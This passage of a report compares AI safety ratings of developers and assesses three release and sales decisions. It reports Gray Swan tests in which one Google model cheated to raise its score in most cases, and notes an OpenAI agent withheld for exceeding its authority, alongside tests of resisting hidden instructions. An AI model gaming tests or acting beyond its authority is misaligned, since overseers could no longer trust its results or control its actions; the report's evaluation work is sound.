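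Most developers did fairly well at stating who decides whether a model goes ahead and on what basis, but did badly on independent checks. Seven of the 12 frameworks gave internal audit no role, and none committed the developer to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Google DeepMind's governance score was low partly because the third version of its framework no longer names the councils that might review a model.

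The researchers chose to rate companies' documents rather than their conduct. xAI received 75 per cent for its promises to publish risk information, although it was late with Grok 4's model card. Anthropic received 25 per cent for board oversight because its policy named no risk committee, although its board now has one. Anthropic's score also applies to a version of its policy that still contained the pledge to pause. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

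The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, includes more evidence of how companies behave. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. The indicators include serious incidents, military work and how companies treat whistleblowers.

| Developer | Framework score | Framework score, governance only | Index grade | Index grade, governance only |
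|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C− |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F | F |

The index grades OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, and DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed.

Companies' conduct affected their grades. The experts thought Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism. But the Future of Life Institute cannot check what companies report and has to assume that it is true. Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey, so a low grade may partly reflect secrecy. The indicators include answering the survey and endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Legal information can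 also be out of date. An evidence sheet that the institute used in 2025 still described xAI as a benefit corporation after the company had given up that status.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025, but the researchers had also changed the criteria, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

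iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the results of tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety company. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting hidden instructions, but another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated to get a better score in 62.8 per cent of cases, so a single grade for Google's models would be misleading. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8 per cent. Gray Swan says it funds the tests and controls the findings itself, but its co-founder, Zico Kolter, has also chaired OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

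### Three decisions compared

None of these ratings is of an individual decision. The table below applies the criteria to three decisions, with "Unknown" where public evidence is insufficient for a judgment.

| Criterion | Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra | Restricting Mythos Preview | Refusing the military's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit and harm | Spared customers an agent that exceeded its authority, but delayed its improvements. Unknown: how much harm it would have done | Let some defenders repair flaws first, but left out others. Unknown: how many attacks this prevented | Kept two limits on Claude's use. Unknown: whether the department planned either use |
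| Marginal risk | Worse on alignment tests than the model already on sale. Unknown: how it compared with rivals' agents | Probably high at first; Anthropic later expected similar models within 6 to 12 months | Probably small, since other developers accepted looser terms |
| Reversibility | High; OpenAI could release it later | High for access; defenders left out could not recover lost time | Partial; Anthropic could still agree, but had already suffered the penalty |
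| Who bears the risk | Mainly OpenAI, if it also stopped using the model. Unknown: whether it did | The public, from attacks; excluded organisations, from the delay | Anthropic and its investors, from the refusal; people under surveillance or attack, from the two uses |
| Evidence beforehand | OpenAI's own tests, not published | Detailed test results, published | Amodei's view of Claude's reliability and of surveillance law. Unknown: which tests supported it |
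| Independent challenge | Researchers raised concerns. Unknown: whether the board's committee took part | Unknown: whether the board or the trust took part | Officials argued against it. Unknown: whether the board or the trust took part |
| Reasons given | Brief, with no pass mark | Full on the danger, thin on the choice of partners | Full, partly because of the lawsuits |
| Earlier commitments | The framework had no category for deception | Stricter than Anthropic's policy required | Consistent with limits Anthropic had always set |
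| Accountability | Unknown: who made the decision | Unknown: who made the decision | Amodei announced it himself, but few people could remove him |
| Legitimacy | Strong; a company may decline to sell a product | Weaker; Anthropic chose who could search everyone's software for flaws | Disputed; Congress had not set limits for every supplier |

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is the easiest of the three decisions to defend on substance and legitimacy, and the hardest to check on procedure. Customers also didn't have to wait long for a newer model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November. That release doesn't show that OpenAI was right to wait in September, because that depends on what its tests had found by then.

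Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The company published strong evidence of the danger and went further than its own rules required, but it gave itself the power to choose who would be protected first. It could partly answer this objection by letting an outside auditor see which organisations asked for access and why it refused some of them.

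Anthropic could reasonably refuse the military's terms to avoid taking part in something it considered wrong, whether or not its refusal prevented it. The refusal looks hard to justify if judged only by its marginal effect, because the department could buy other models. But by that standard, no company should ever refuse a sale that a competitor would make.

A reviewer who credits Anthropic for the two uses it refused should also examine the uses it allowed and could not monitor. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) describes reports linking Anthropic's technology to an attack on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 girls. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system. He added that even if it had been used in the attack, that would not have crossed the company's limits, because a person made the final decision.

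OpenAI and Anthropic could fill several of the gaps in the table by publishing a single page naming who decided and who objected. No document could show how many attacks the Mythos restriction prevented, or what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done if customers had used it. Even a reviewer with full access would have to judge the companies' estimates of both.
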